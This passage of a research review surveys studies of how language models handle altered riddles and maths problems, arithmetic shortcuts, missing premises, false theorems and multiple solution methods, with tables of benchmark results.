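Accuracy hardly changed while this share was below about 40% and fell sharply above that. When a reasoning model got an answer wrong, the share tended to grow as the working went on, which suggests that the model drifted back to the familiar solution. But because the measure only compares texts, a model that discusses the Fibonacci sequence in order to reject it would also raise the share, so the share can't be read as a count of answers that used the old method.

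Their most useful evidence about difficulty comes from an experiment in which they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning early and made it answer:

| Problems | Full reasoning | Reasoning cut off early |
|---|---|---|
| Original AIME | 72.8% | 28.7% |
| Altered AIME | 29.6% | 51.5% |
| Original MATH | 85.5% | 68.0% |
| Altered MATH | 30.6% | 42.0% |

The altered AIME problems were apparently easier than the originals, because the model did much better on them when it had little time to reason, but with full reasoning it did much worse on them. The extra reasoning that helped it solve the originals seems to have led it away from correct answers to the altered problems. The MATH results are less clear because the model did worse on the altered problems in both conditions, so some of those may be harder.

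Telling Qwen3-32B not to look for typing errors or other unusual readings helped only somewhat. Three versions of this instruction raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%.

### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models and 100 adults on 30 pairs of riddles. Each pair contains an original riddle and an altered version that looks like it but no longer has the trick. Unlike the puzzle experiments above, the study measured how difficult people find the altered versions.

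In one original puzzle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, so they must be a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so they can be four people. In another original, the solver must find a number that stays the same when you add it to itself and multiply the result by 4. Only 0 works, since 8x = x. The altered version replaces multiplying by 4 with dividing by 2, so every number works, since 2x/2 = x. A solver who again answers 0 gives a number that works but misses that every other number does too.

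People found the altered riddles easier, answering 80.5% of them correctly but only 50.5% of the originals. The models' accuracy fell from 84.9% on the originals to 50.7% on the altered riddles. This is good evidence that the models did not score lower because the altered riddles were harder, at least if difficulty is judged by how well people do.

Of the nine models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% used inventive reasoning, which relies on wordplay or some other unusual interpretation, rather than literal reasoning. This is the closest figure in any of these studies to an old-method share, although it includes any inventive answer and not only the answer to the original riddle. The models gave inventive answers to 49.7% of the altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people. A language model classified the models' answers, and its judgements of accuracy and strategy agreed well with those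 of a person who checked 240 of them. Two people classified the human participants' answers into the same categories.

These averages hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
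| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The last column comes from a memory test in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. Better recall of a riddle went with more success on the original and less on the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for originals and by 0.76 for altered riddles. Familiarity with the originals therefore seems to have hurt performance on the altered riddles somewhat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones.

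It may be unfair to call all of the inventive answers failures of reasoning. Someone who asks "What am I?" usually expects a clever answer, so looking for a trick is often sensible. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may be a rational response to the riddles in the training data, but they argue that the models failed to check whether these questions needed a trick. The objection is weaker in mathematics, because 1/12 is the wrong probability for the round-table problem even if a solver had good reason to expect that three neighbours are enough.

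### Changing the rules of arithmetic

Judging whether an answer to a riddle follows the old approach takes some interpretation, but in arithmetic a program can calculate the usual answer and check whether the model gave it. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) uses this check in a test with nine changes to the rules of arithmetic. The program creates new questions each time, so a model can't have memorised them.

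One rule adds a constant to every result. If the constant is 5, then 123 + 10 gives 138 instead of 133. Another reverses the digits of each number before the calculation and the digits of the result after it. With this rule, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 01, which is 322, so the answer is 223. Other rules swap two digits, exchange operations such as addition and multiplication, or change the sign of the result.

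The researchers told the models the rule, gave them examples from which to work it out, or did both. These are the average scores over five sets of 405 questions:

| Model | Rule only | 512 examples only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.5% | 65.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.7% | 51.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 47.2% | 76.9% |

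When given neither the rule nor any examples, most models scored just under 20%, which is how often the usual answer happens to be right under the new rules. They had no information to suggest a different answer. Reverting to the usual answer is evidence of an ingrained habit only if the model has enough information to do better.

O'Brien and colleagues analysed the errors of Qwen2.5-72B in more detail. With more examples, the model gave the usual answer less often and made more failed attempts to apply the new rule. It did very well when the rule added a constant or changed the sign, since these changes need just one extra step. When the rule swapped or reversed digits, it still often gave the usual answer after 512 examples.

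This complicates the reply to the difficulty objection. The model fell back on ordinary arithmetic mostly when the new rule was hard to work out or apply, so an old-method answer can be a last resort for a solver who has noticed the change but can't deal with it. To distinguish this from habit, an examiner can state the change outright and check whether the solver understands it, as Wu and colleagues did for number bases. If a model understands the change and can do all the necessary steps but still gives the old-method answer, habit is the more likely cause.

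Training on changed rules may not teach a model to handle changes in general. After O'Brien and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of all nine rules, its score on new questions rose by 55 points when the rule changed the sign, but fell by 21 points when the rule swapped digits. In another experiment, they trained it on eight rules and tested it on the ninth, and it improved clearly only when the ninth rule was the change of sign.

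### Training a model to use one strategy

A model's training usually includes so much mathematics that nobody can say exactly which methods it has practised. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by giving a small model extra training on one type of problem, then testing it on similar-looking problems that needed a different strategy. This resembles Luchins's experiments, in which people practised one method of measuring water before they met a problem that method did not solve.

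One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three C's, two A's and two T's. The practised strategy is to consider each possible number of C's separately. There are 40 words with three C's, 60 with two and 30 with one, so the total is 130. The test problem asks for words of length *n* when there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing all the cases is now impractical, but it is much shorter to count all the words and subtract those that use too many copies of a letter. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat one letter *n* times break the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

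The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They used about 1,000 training examples for each type of problem. The model improved on the practised problems, in one case by 56 points, but its accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed low and was often 0%. Its accuracy on these rose noticeably in only one case, by 10 points, and there it still used the simple strategy and solved only the problems easy enough for that to work.

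Near-zero scores are difficult to interpret because such a small model may not have been able to find the new strategies even without the extra training. It usually solved fewer than 20% of these problems beforehand. The exception was problems about the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that do not depend on one another. The model solved 70% of the rank problems that called for an unfamiliar strategy before training on the ordinary method, and 40% afterwards, so training on one method apparently made it worse at using another. This drop is stronger evidence than a low score, but it comes from one type of problem out of seven.

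*OMEGA* also tests larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, but only on increasingly complex versions of familiar problems. The near-zero results are therefore little evidence about whether leading models can find a new strategy.

### Results for current models

Most of these percentages are out of date. The models in the MATH-Perturb table come from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far stronger at mathematics. They would probably do much better on the variants that break the familiar method, if only because they make fewer ordinary mistakes. Yan and colleagues and Jang and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, so their finding that long reasoning can make a model more likely to return to a familiar solution may not apply to newer reasoning models.

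The best evidence about recent models comes from the riddles. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the leading models of early 2026, still answered most of the altered riddles as if they contained a trick. But Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine models without their extended reasoning modes, and riddles are very different from competition mathematics. The arithmetic results for GPT-5 are more encouraging, since it was right 96% of the time when it had both the rule and many examples.

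In these tests, several leading models of early 2026 still used a familiar approach where it did not apply, at least when they answered quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often, even though the original riddles were just as familiar to it. To find out whether the leading models still do this in mathematics, researchers would need to test them with extended reasoning on new variants that make the familiar method fail but are no harder than the original problems.

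## Choosing a shortcut when it fits and refusing it when it does not

Altered problems give only indirect evidence of whether a solver knows when a method applies, because researchers must infer this from wrong answers. Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a shortcut would help, or remove a condition that every method needs and check whether the model's response identifies what is missing.

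### Matched problems with and without a shortcut

The easiest way to work out 98 × 14 is to take 100 × 14 = 1,400 and subtract 2 × 14 = 28, which gives 1,372. The same idea is little use for 73 × 14, because 73 isn't close to a round number. Zhuang and colleagues built SenseMath from contrasts like this one, with eight kinds of shortcut:

| Kind of shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| Round to powers of 10 | 10,200 × 9,800 is about 10,000 × 10,000 |
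| Split off a round number | 99 × 37 = (100 − 1) × 37 |
| Compare distances from a benchmark | 11/12 is closer to 1 than 10/11 is |
| Cancel nearly equal terms | 71 + 28 − 27 = 71 + 1 |
| Round to convenient numbers | 248 × 4,012 is about 250 × 4,000 |
| Use a familiar landmark | 49% is about a half |
| Rearrange an equation | 23 + 22 = __ + 18 |
| Rule out answer options | 70 × 16 must end in 0 |

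They wrote 50 question templates for each of the eight kinds and produced each template with numbers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 digits. Longer numbers need not make a shortcut harder, since the reasoning in the table also shows that 1111/1112 is closer to 1 than 1110/1111. Every question has three versions. The strong version has a clean shortcut, the weak version has a shortcut that still leaves some calculation, and the control version is meant to have none. This gives 8 × 50 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 multiple-choice items.

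### Shortcuts with and without encouragement

The researchers gave five models the items with three different instructions. The ordinary one asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another encouraged easy calculations, intuition and estimation, without naming any shortcut. The strictest forbade shortcuts and asked for every calculation digit by digit. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each reply had used a shortcut. These are the percentages that did on four-digit items:

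| Model | Strong, ordinary | Control, ordinary | Strong, encouraged | Control, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 18 | 77 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 | 1 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 25 | 86 | 88 |
| Qwen3-30B | 39 | 33 | 86 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 24 | 78 | 69 |

On strong items, the models took a shortcut in 20–39% of replies to the ordinary prompt and 68–86% of replies when encouraged to use one. They could evidently attempt many shortcuts that they didn't use unprompted, like the students who knew a shorter method but started with the standard one. Rarely using a shortcut unprompted is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know it. The ordinary prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may have made shortcuts less frequent.

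Encouragement led the models to take shortcuts but did not make them better at choosing where to take them. The difference in shortcut use between strong and control items was 6 to 19 points with the ordinary instruction. With encouragement, it was slightly negative for every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

The rates are rough. When a person labelled 100 of the replies, the resulting rates had a correlation of 0.85 with those from GPT-4.1-mini's labels across models and conditions, but the two sets of rates differed by 19 points on average. The person counted more kinds of rounding as shortcuts than GPT-4.1-mini did.

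### When full calculation is the better choice

People take shortcuts to save effort and avoid slips, but a model that calculates reliably has less to gain from them. On two-digit strong items, GPT-4.1-mini scored 99% with the ordinary instruction while taking shortcuts in only 16% of its replies. Encouraging it to take shortcuts raised its shortcut use to 70% and its score to 100%.

Four-digit items left more room for improvement. These are the percentages that the two GPT models got right:

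| Model and items | Ordinary | Shortcuts encouraged | Shortcuts forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, strong | 88 | 96 | 91 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, control | 76 | 83 | 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini, strong | 78 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4o-mini, control | 65 | 63 | 87 |

GPT-4o-mini did best on both strong and control items when it calculated everything in full, so shortcuts would not have improved its accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini would have done best by taking shortcuts on strong items and calculating in full on control items, but its average over the two would have been 93%, only slightly better than the 90.5% it got by always calculating in full. A solver could therefore recognise exactly when a shortcut applies and still reasonably calculate in full.

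Encouragement helped more when the numbers were longer. On eight-digit strong items, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 80% to 95% and Qwen3-30B's from 57% to 74%. But GPT-4.1-mini gained even more on control items, from 65% to 83%, so finding the intended shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that the researchers limited replies to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), which may be too few for a long multiplication. The two smallest models gained little or got worse. On four-digit control items, Qwen3-8B fell from 65% to 53%.

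### Judging whether a shortcut applies

In the judgement task, Zhuang and colleagues asked models whether mental maths or a clever observation would make a problem significantly faster to solve. GPT-4o-mini answered yes to every item, and Qwen3-8B never answered no to the control items, which had no shortcut. Llama-3.1-8B answered no to the most control items, 21%, but it also answered no to 17% of the items with a strong shortcut, so it barely distinguished the two. This is not visible in the overall scores of 61% to 66%, because about two-thirds of the items had a shortcut and a model that always answered yes scored 66%.

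Some of these yes answers were probably right. One control item is 47 × 40, which is 47 × 4 with a zero added. Another, designed so that nobody could rule out options, is 33 × 87, with the options 3031, 2973, 3187 and 2871. The last digit must be 1, and the product must be less than 33 × 90 = 2970, so only 2871 is possible. Zhuang and colleagues checked that a program using only the intended shortcuts scored at least 70% on strong items and about 25%, or chance, on control items. The intended shortcuts therefore usually fail on control items, but the models were asked about any shortcut. It would be fairer to ask about a particular one, such as whether replacing 73 with a nearby round number would save work.

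A model can also be more selective in using shortcuts than in judging whether one is available. GPT-4.1-mini labelled 84% of control items as having a shortcut, but it used one on only 1% of four-digit control items when it solved them with the ordinary instruction. When shown finished solutions, it correctly classified 91% of them by whether they used a shortcut.

### Writing problems that have a shortcut

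The hardest task was writing a new pair of problems, one with a given kind of shortcut and one without. A program then checked each pair in six ways, including whether the answers were correct and whether the shortcut worked. Out of 96 attempts, Qwen3-30B passed all six checks 23 times, Qwen3-8B 19 times, GPT-4.1-mini 17 times, GPT-4o-mini 9 times and Llama-3.1-8B twice.

The models most often failed by writing a problem that didn't allow the required shortcut. When asked for a product that is easy to estimate by rounding to powers of 10, Llama-3.1-8B offered 8,500 × 9,600, but rounding both numbers to 10,000 gives an estimate more than 20% too high. GPT-4o-mini offered 4,800 × 2,100, to be rounded to 5,000 × 2,000. This estimate is within 1% of the exact product, but the problem failed because 5,000 and 2,000 aren't powers of 10. The checks were strict, and more than half of each model's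 attempts passed four or five of them. Still, writing a valid problem requires knowing what makes the shortcut work, and a solver can often use the shortcut without knowing this.

### Training on shortcuts

Zhuang and colleagues also tried to teach shortcuts to the two smallest models. They collected a short solution and a long one for each of 500 MATH problems. They trained some versions of the models to prefer one kind of solution over the other, and other versions to imitate one kind or both.

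On 200 other problems, Qwen3-8B's best score when encouraged to use shortcuts rose from 65% to 68%, only six more problems, while its use of shortcuts fell from 36.5% to 23.5%. After Llama-3.1-8B imitated both kinds of solution, its accuracy with the ordinary instruction rose from 21.5% to 37.5%, but its shortcut use fell slightly, from 5.5% to 4%. Greater use of shortcuts therefore can't explain either improvement. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the long solutions worked nearly as well as training it to prefer the short ones, with scores of 66% and 67% under the ordinary instruction.

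*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* reports a similar result for accuracy and method. Worked examples made GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models more accurate but did not reduce the number of steps in their solutions.

### Insight or exhaustive search

The SenseMath models were all small or old by 2026. Han, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, tested stronger ones, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on harder problems. They took 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers from those that users of a puzzle website had rated most difficult. They called a solution brute force if it searched through possibilities until one worked, and creative if an insight made most of the search unnecessary.

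One puzzle asks for a six-digit number, and one of its clues involves the sum of that number and its five rotations (416723 + 167234 + 672341 and so on). Each digit appears once in every place, so the sum is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution starts with this clue, which quickly rules out most candidates. O3 left the clue until last and checked it by writing out all six numbers and adding them.

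The stronger models used brute force less often than the weaker ones, but all of them sometimes used it on problems that the human solution solved by insight. Telling the models to reason rigorously and avoid guesswork reduced brute force, as did giving them a hint, and doing both reduced it most. O3 classified the solutions, including its own, so these results are less certain than the accuracy scores.

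Models were also more likely to use brute force on problems whose human solution they could not summarise accurately. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the insight was beyond the models. Another possible explanation is that hard problems make both the search and the summary more likely to go wrong. A search that covers every possibility is a valid proof, and for a fast calculator it may be the most sensible method. It shows a lack of depth only if the solver would still search when there were too many possibilities to check.

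### Textbook shortcuts that stop working

For newer models, the best evidence comes from engineering. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on mechanics problems where the usual textbook shortcuts give a wrong answer. The shortcuts treat two kinds of behaviour separately, such as a beam bending elastically and a beam bending permanently, but in these problems both matter. In a problem about a curved strip, one shortcut predicts the snap-through force to within 0.3% but gets the bending moment at the clamp wrong by 68%.

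Seven of the models solved at least 22 of the 25 problems, and GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs. Five others solved between 13 and 19, and most of their wrong answers were ones that a textbook shortcut would produce. The two weakest models solved none and mostly made other errors. Fairly capable models therefore typically erred by applying a shortcut beyond its limits, a mistake the best models rarely made.

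### Problems with a missing condition

A problem can also lack information that every method needs. Suppose James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. If the problem omits the length of a sprint, nobody can answer it, but the template "multiply the numbers" still gives 9.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such problems exactly. Let P be the set of premises and F(P, Q) the set of answers to question Q that follow from them. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if

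|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

so the full problem has exactly one answer and the shortened problem does not. They removed a condition from 582 GSM8K problems and 58 MATH problems. These are some of the results, with reply lengths in tokens:

| Model | GSM8K gaps reported | MATH gaps reported | Reply length, complete GSM8K | Reply length, incomplete GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 15.4% | 212 | 202 |
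| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 5.8% | 156 | 103 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 30.8% | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 11.5% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3.8% | 1,226 | 3,246 |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a condition was missing from the question. They often identified the gap early, then expressed doubt about it, went back over the question and guessed what the user had meant. Most were worse at reporting gaps than models without reasoning training, but o1 was an exception. This resembles Jang and colleagues' finding that long reasoning could lead a model back to a familiar solution after it had identified the change in the problem.

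Helpfulness could explain why a model fills a gap in a problem, especially if it hasn't been told that the problem might have no answer. *TreeCut* (2025) gave models that warning, but at one level of difficulty GPT-4o recognised only 39% of the unanswerable problems, although it solved 84% of the answerable ones. Helpfulness alone is therefore not a good explanation.

Permission to call a problem unsolvable does help other models. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested six open-weight models on 313 solvable problems and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by removing or contradicting essential information. With an ordinary prompt, even the two best models rejected only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems. When the prompt allowed them to call a problem unsolvable, all six rejected far more, but they also wrongly rejected more of the solvable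 ones, which a test scored only on unsolvable problems would not detect.

### Proving false statements

At research level, ability to solve problems and ability to reject them can be far apart. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, in which researchers took statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers and altered them so that they were false, for example by reversing an implication. They then asked models for a proof. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it could not prove it. The table compares the results with scores on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where models write proofs of true statements:

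| Model | Olympiad | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at the Olympiad but claimed to prove more than twice as many false statements.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, found a less regular pattern. They gave models 99 problems rejected from their benchmark because the problems were contradictory, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. To pass, a model had to identify the flaw. GLM-5, an open-weight model, scored highest at 49.5%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, although it solved 26.4% of the benchmark's hardest valid problems and GLM-5 solved only 9.6%. The flawed problems have no valid counterparts, so some of GLM-5's lead could come from a general tendency to report flaws.

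### Noticing a flaw without rejecting the problem

Yang and Wang avoided that difficulty by pairing each flawed problem with a valid one. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads make the left end rise by 3.49 mm. In the valid version, the gauge reading agrees with this. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the left end moving down by 2.84 mm, which is impossible. The models received no warning and had to finish by marking each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

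Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Others did far worse than expected from their ability to solve problems. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 separate valid problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 flawed ones, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. The score of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is misleading. It rejected 10 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 of the valid versions, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

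Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them. The models pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they then ignored or corrected the bad information, solved the repaired problem and marked the original as solved. A program that read only the final status would miss the flaw, although an engineer who read the whole reply would learn about it. Eight of the 12 cases were about the beam, where ignoring the gauge is a natural repair.

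Whether this counts as a failure depends on the marking scheme. *BrokenMath* (2025) uses competition theorems altered to be false, and a reply earns full credit if it finds the error, states a corrected theorem and proves it. That rule is better for testing procedural knowledge, because the solver has recognised which condition fails and what would restore it. The final status mostly measures how the model reports its conclusion.

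The choice of labels alone can change the result. In a later experiment, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the defect, without telling it to look for one:

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, "cannot solve" | Flawed problems rejected, "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" | Valid problems solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
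| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Some of this improvement may come from better checking, not only better reporting, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier failures. Results also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 12 of the problems here, but had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in three earlier runs with the "cannot solve" label. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or was inconsistent.

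### Theorems used outside their conditions

Flawed questions like these are less common in research mathematics than sound questions to which a seemingly relevant theorem does not apply. A solver who knows only the theorem's conclusion, and not its conditions, will use it anyway.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports a manual check of eight proofs written by models. Each proof depended on at least one unjustified assumption. In one case, the model relied on a real theorem about an untwisted setting, but the question was specifically about a twisted one. An automatic search for such assumptions failed to flag four of the eight proofs. Also checking that each named theorem's conditions held would have caught three of those four.

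Researchers can train models to make this kind of check. *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a geometry example involving a lemma about bi-invariant metrics, which are ways of measuring distance that stay the same under multiplication from either side. The problem guaranteed this only for multiplication from the left. An ordinary model accepted the lemma, but a model trained to write out a lemma's preconditions before using it identified the mismatch and rejected it. This single example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the training works. The written check does let an examiner see which condition the model compared with the problem.

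## Finding several methods for one problem

A solver who knows only one method cannot choose between methods, so the three-phase equation test asked students to write as many solutions as they could. Researchers now give language models a similar task using competition problems, where the methods can differ from each other much more than two ways of solving a linear equation do.

In one such problem, a child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds towers 8 cubes high, leaving one cube over. The question is how many different towers are possible. One method is to count the towers separately for each colour of the leftover cube. If it is red, the tower contains 1 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, which can be stacked in 8!/(1!3!4!) = 280 different orders. There are 420 towers if the leftover cube is blue and 560 if it is green, so the total is 1,260.

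The other method needs no cases. Putting the leftover cube on top turns each tower into an arrangement of all nine cubes, and removing the top cube reverses this. The towers and the arrangements therefore match one to one (a bijection). The nine cubes can be arranged in 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260 ways.

### Four models and 217 human methods

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people on this problem and 79 others from American school competitions. They took human solutions from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people post and discuss solutions, and sorted them into 217 methods, one to six per problem. They counted two solutions as the same method if both depended on the same decisive step. To check the sorting, two pairs of people worked separately on 30 of the problems, and the members of each pair agreed on 93% of their decisions overall.

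Each of four models answered every problem twice. One prompt asked for a single solution. The other asked for "multiple distinct strategies" and explained that different algebra or a different order of calculation does not make a new strategy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash then matched each solution to one of the human methods or marked it as new. They disagreed about 184 of 924 solutions, and people decided those cases. These are the results:

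| Model | Correct when asked for one solution | Valid methods found | Human methods found | New methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 (69.1%) | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 130 (59.9%) | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 128 (59.0%) | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 100 (46.1%) | 10 |
| All four together | | 225 | 175 (80.6%) | 50 |

All four models solved nearly every problem, but the number of methods they found varied widely. An accuracy score of 95% or more is therefore a poor indicator of how many methods a model can produce.

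Claude's low count may have a different cause from the others. When asked for several methods, it gave at least one correct solution to only 86% of problems, and its success rate in geometry fell from 100% to 75%. Yang and colleagues reproduce one geometry solution in which Claude calculates an area, flags the result as doubtful and starts again several times before giving a wrong answer. They mostly kept each company's default settings, so Claude may have done less reasoning before it began to write.

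The 50 new methods were absent from the collected human solutions, but they were not necessarily new to mathematics. One problem asks for the probability that someone who starts at 0, and moves one step up or down at each of 8 coin tosses, reaches 4 at some point. Most of the human solutions count cases. Gemini instead used the reflection principle, a standard tool in probability theory. Reversing every toss after the first visit to 4 turns a path that reaches 4 but ends below it into one that ends above 4, and vice versa, so there are equally many of each. Nine paths end above 4 and 28 end exactly at 4, so 9 + 9 + 28 = 46 of the 256 paths reach it, and the probability is 23/128.

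*Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark that tested more directly for new methods. Models saw a problem with some of its known solutions and had to give a different one. They solved fewer of the harder problems, but their correct solutions to these were more likely to be new.

### Asking again

A single reply can understate what a model knows. Yang and colleagues gave the prompt for several methods twice more on 20 of the problems, for which they had 55 human methods. These are the numbers of human methods each model had found after each run:

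| Model | First run | After two runs | After three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 36 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 27 | 30 |

The gains mostly shrank, and even Gemini had found only 71% of the human methods after three runs. By then DeepSeek had almost caught up with Gemini, so the large difference between them in the first run was partly luck.

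It is too early to treat these totals as the most methods the models can find. The prompt did not specify how many methods to give, so a model that stopped after two had followed the instruction. The model also could not see its solutions from earlier runs, whereas a student looking for another method can see the ones already on the page. A better test would show the model its earlier solutions and keep asking for another until it could not find one.

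### One model against many people

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of people, but they compared each model on its own with a total pooled from many people. They did not test how many methods one person would find. A strong competitor might well know fewer than 69% of the methods on a website that thousands of people can contribute to.

Pooling the models too makes the comparison fairer. Together, they found 175 of the human methods and 50 others, and this total of 225 is slightly more than the 217 in the human collection. They found more methods than people did in combinatorics (52 against 43), probability (48 against 39) and algebra (39 against 37), but fewer in number theory (41 against 45) and geometry (45 against 53). The shortfall in geometry is therefore the best evidence of a real gap between models and people, although it comes from only 16 problems.

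This comparison is still uneven. People seldom post a method that is already on the page, and they may leave out methods they find dull, so the website probably doesn't list every method its users know. The models may have seen these solutions in training, and Yang and colleagues accept that this could have raised the models' scores. A model that has read both solutions to the cube problem can produce both from memory, which would show that it has two templates.

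The totals also depend on how finely the researchers divide methods. On the cube problem, GPT-5.4 began with all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour a tower of 8 cubes. It subtracted the towers with too many red, blue or green cubes, then added back those it had subtracted twice, and again got 1,260. Yang and colleagues classed this as the case-split method, but many mathematicians would call it a third method because it never considers which cube is left over. The researchers merged similar human solutions in the same way, so their grouping doesn't clearly favour humans or models, but a finer division could change every number in the table.

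### Several methods, but no choice among them

Star and his colleagues also had students choose the best of their solutions. Yang and colleagues did not ask the models which method was best, and they explicitly excluded the kind of flexibility that Star studied in equation solving. Under their rules, solving 3(x + 1) = 15 by first dividing both sides by 3 would probably count as the same method as first multiplying out the bracket, because only the order of calculation differs.

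A solver can also list many methods without knowing where each one works. If the child's towers are only 7 cubes high, two cubes are left over. These can go on top in two orders if their colours differ, but in only one if they are the same colour. Towers therefore no longer match one-to-one with arrangements of all nine cubes, and a solver who relies on that match will again answer 1,260. Splitting the towers into six cases, one for each pair of leftover colours, gives the correct answer, 805. A model that lists both methods for the original problem but answers 1,260 here has applied one of them where it doesn't work.

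Experiments with logic puzzles suggest that a model can use a strategy it rarely chooses. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) gave small models puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. When the prompt didn't specify a strategy, the model Phi-4 assumed something and looked for a contradiction in 88% of its replies. It built a chain of deductions from the statements in only 12%, but this rose to 61% when the prompt included an instruction to do so.

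No strategy was much better than the others. Phi-4 solved 47% of the puzzles with no instruction and between 45% and 49% with each of the four strategies. But at least one of the prompts led to the right answer on 83% of the puzzles, which the researchers take as a sign of how much a better choice of strategy could help. This probably overstates the benefit, because the model's answers are partly random and several attempts with the same strategy would also have solved more puzzles than one. To measure the benefit, the researchers would need to compare one attempt with each of the four strategies to four attempts with a single strategy.

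### Deciding whether two solutions use different methods

Most benchmarks check only the final answer, as *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out, so they don't have to tell methods apart. Researchers who count methods have often relied on wording. They check which pairs of neighbouring words two solutions share, or compare numerical representations of the solutions' meaning, as Jang and colleagues did.

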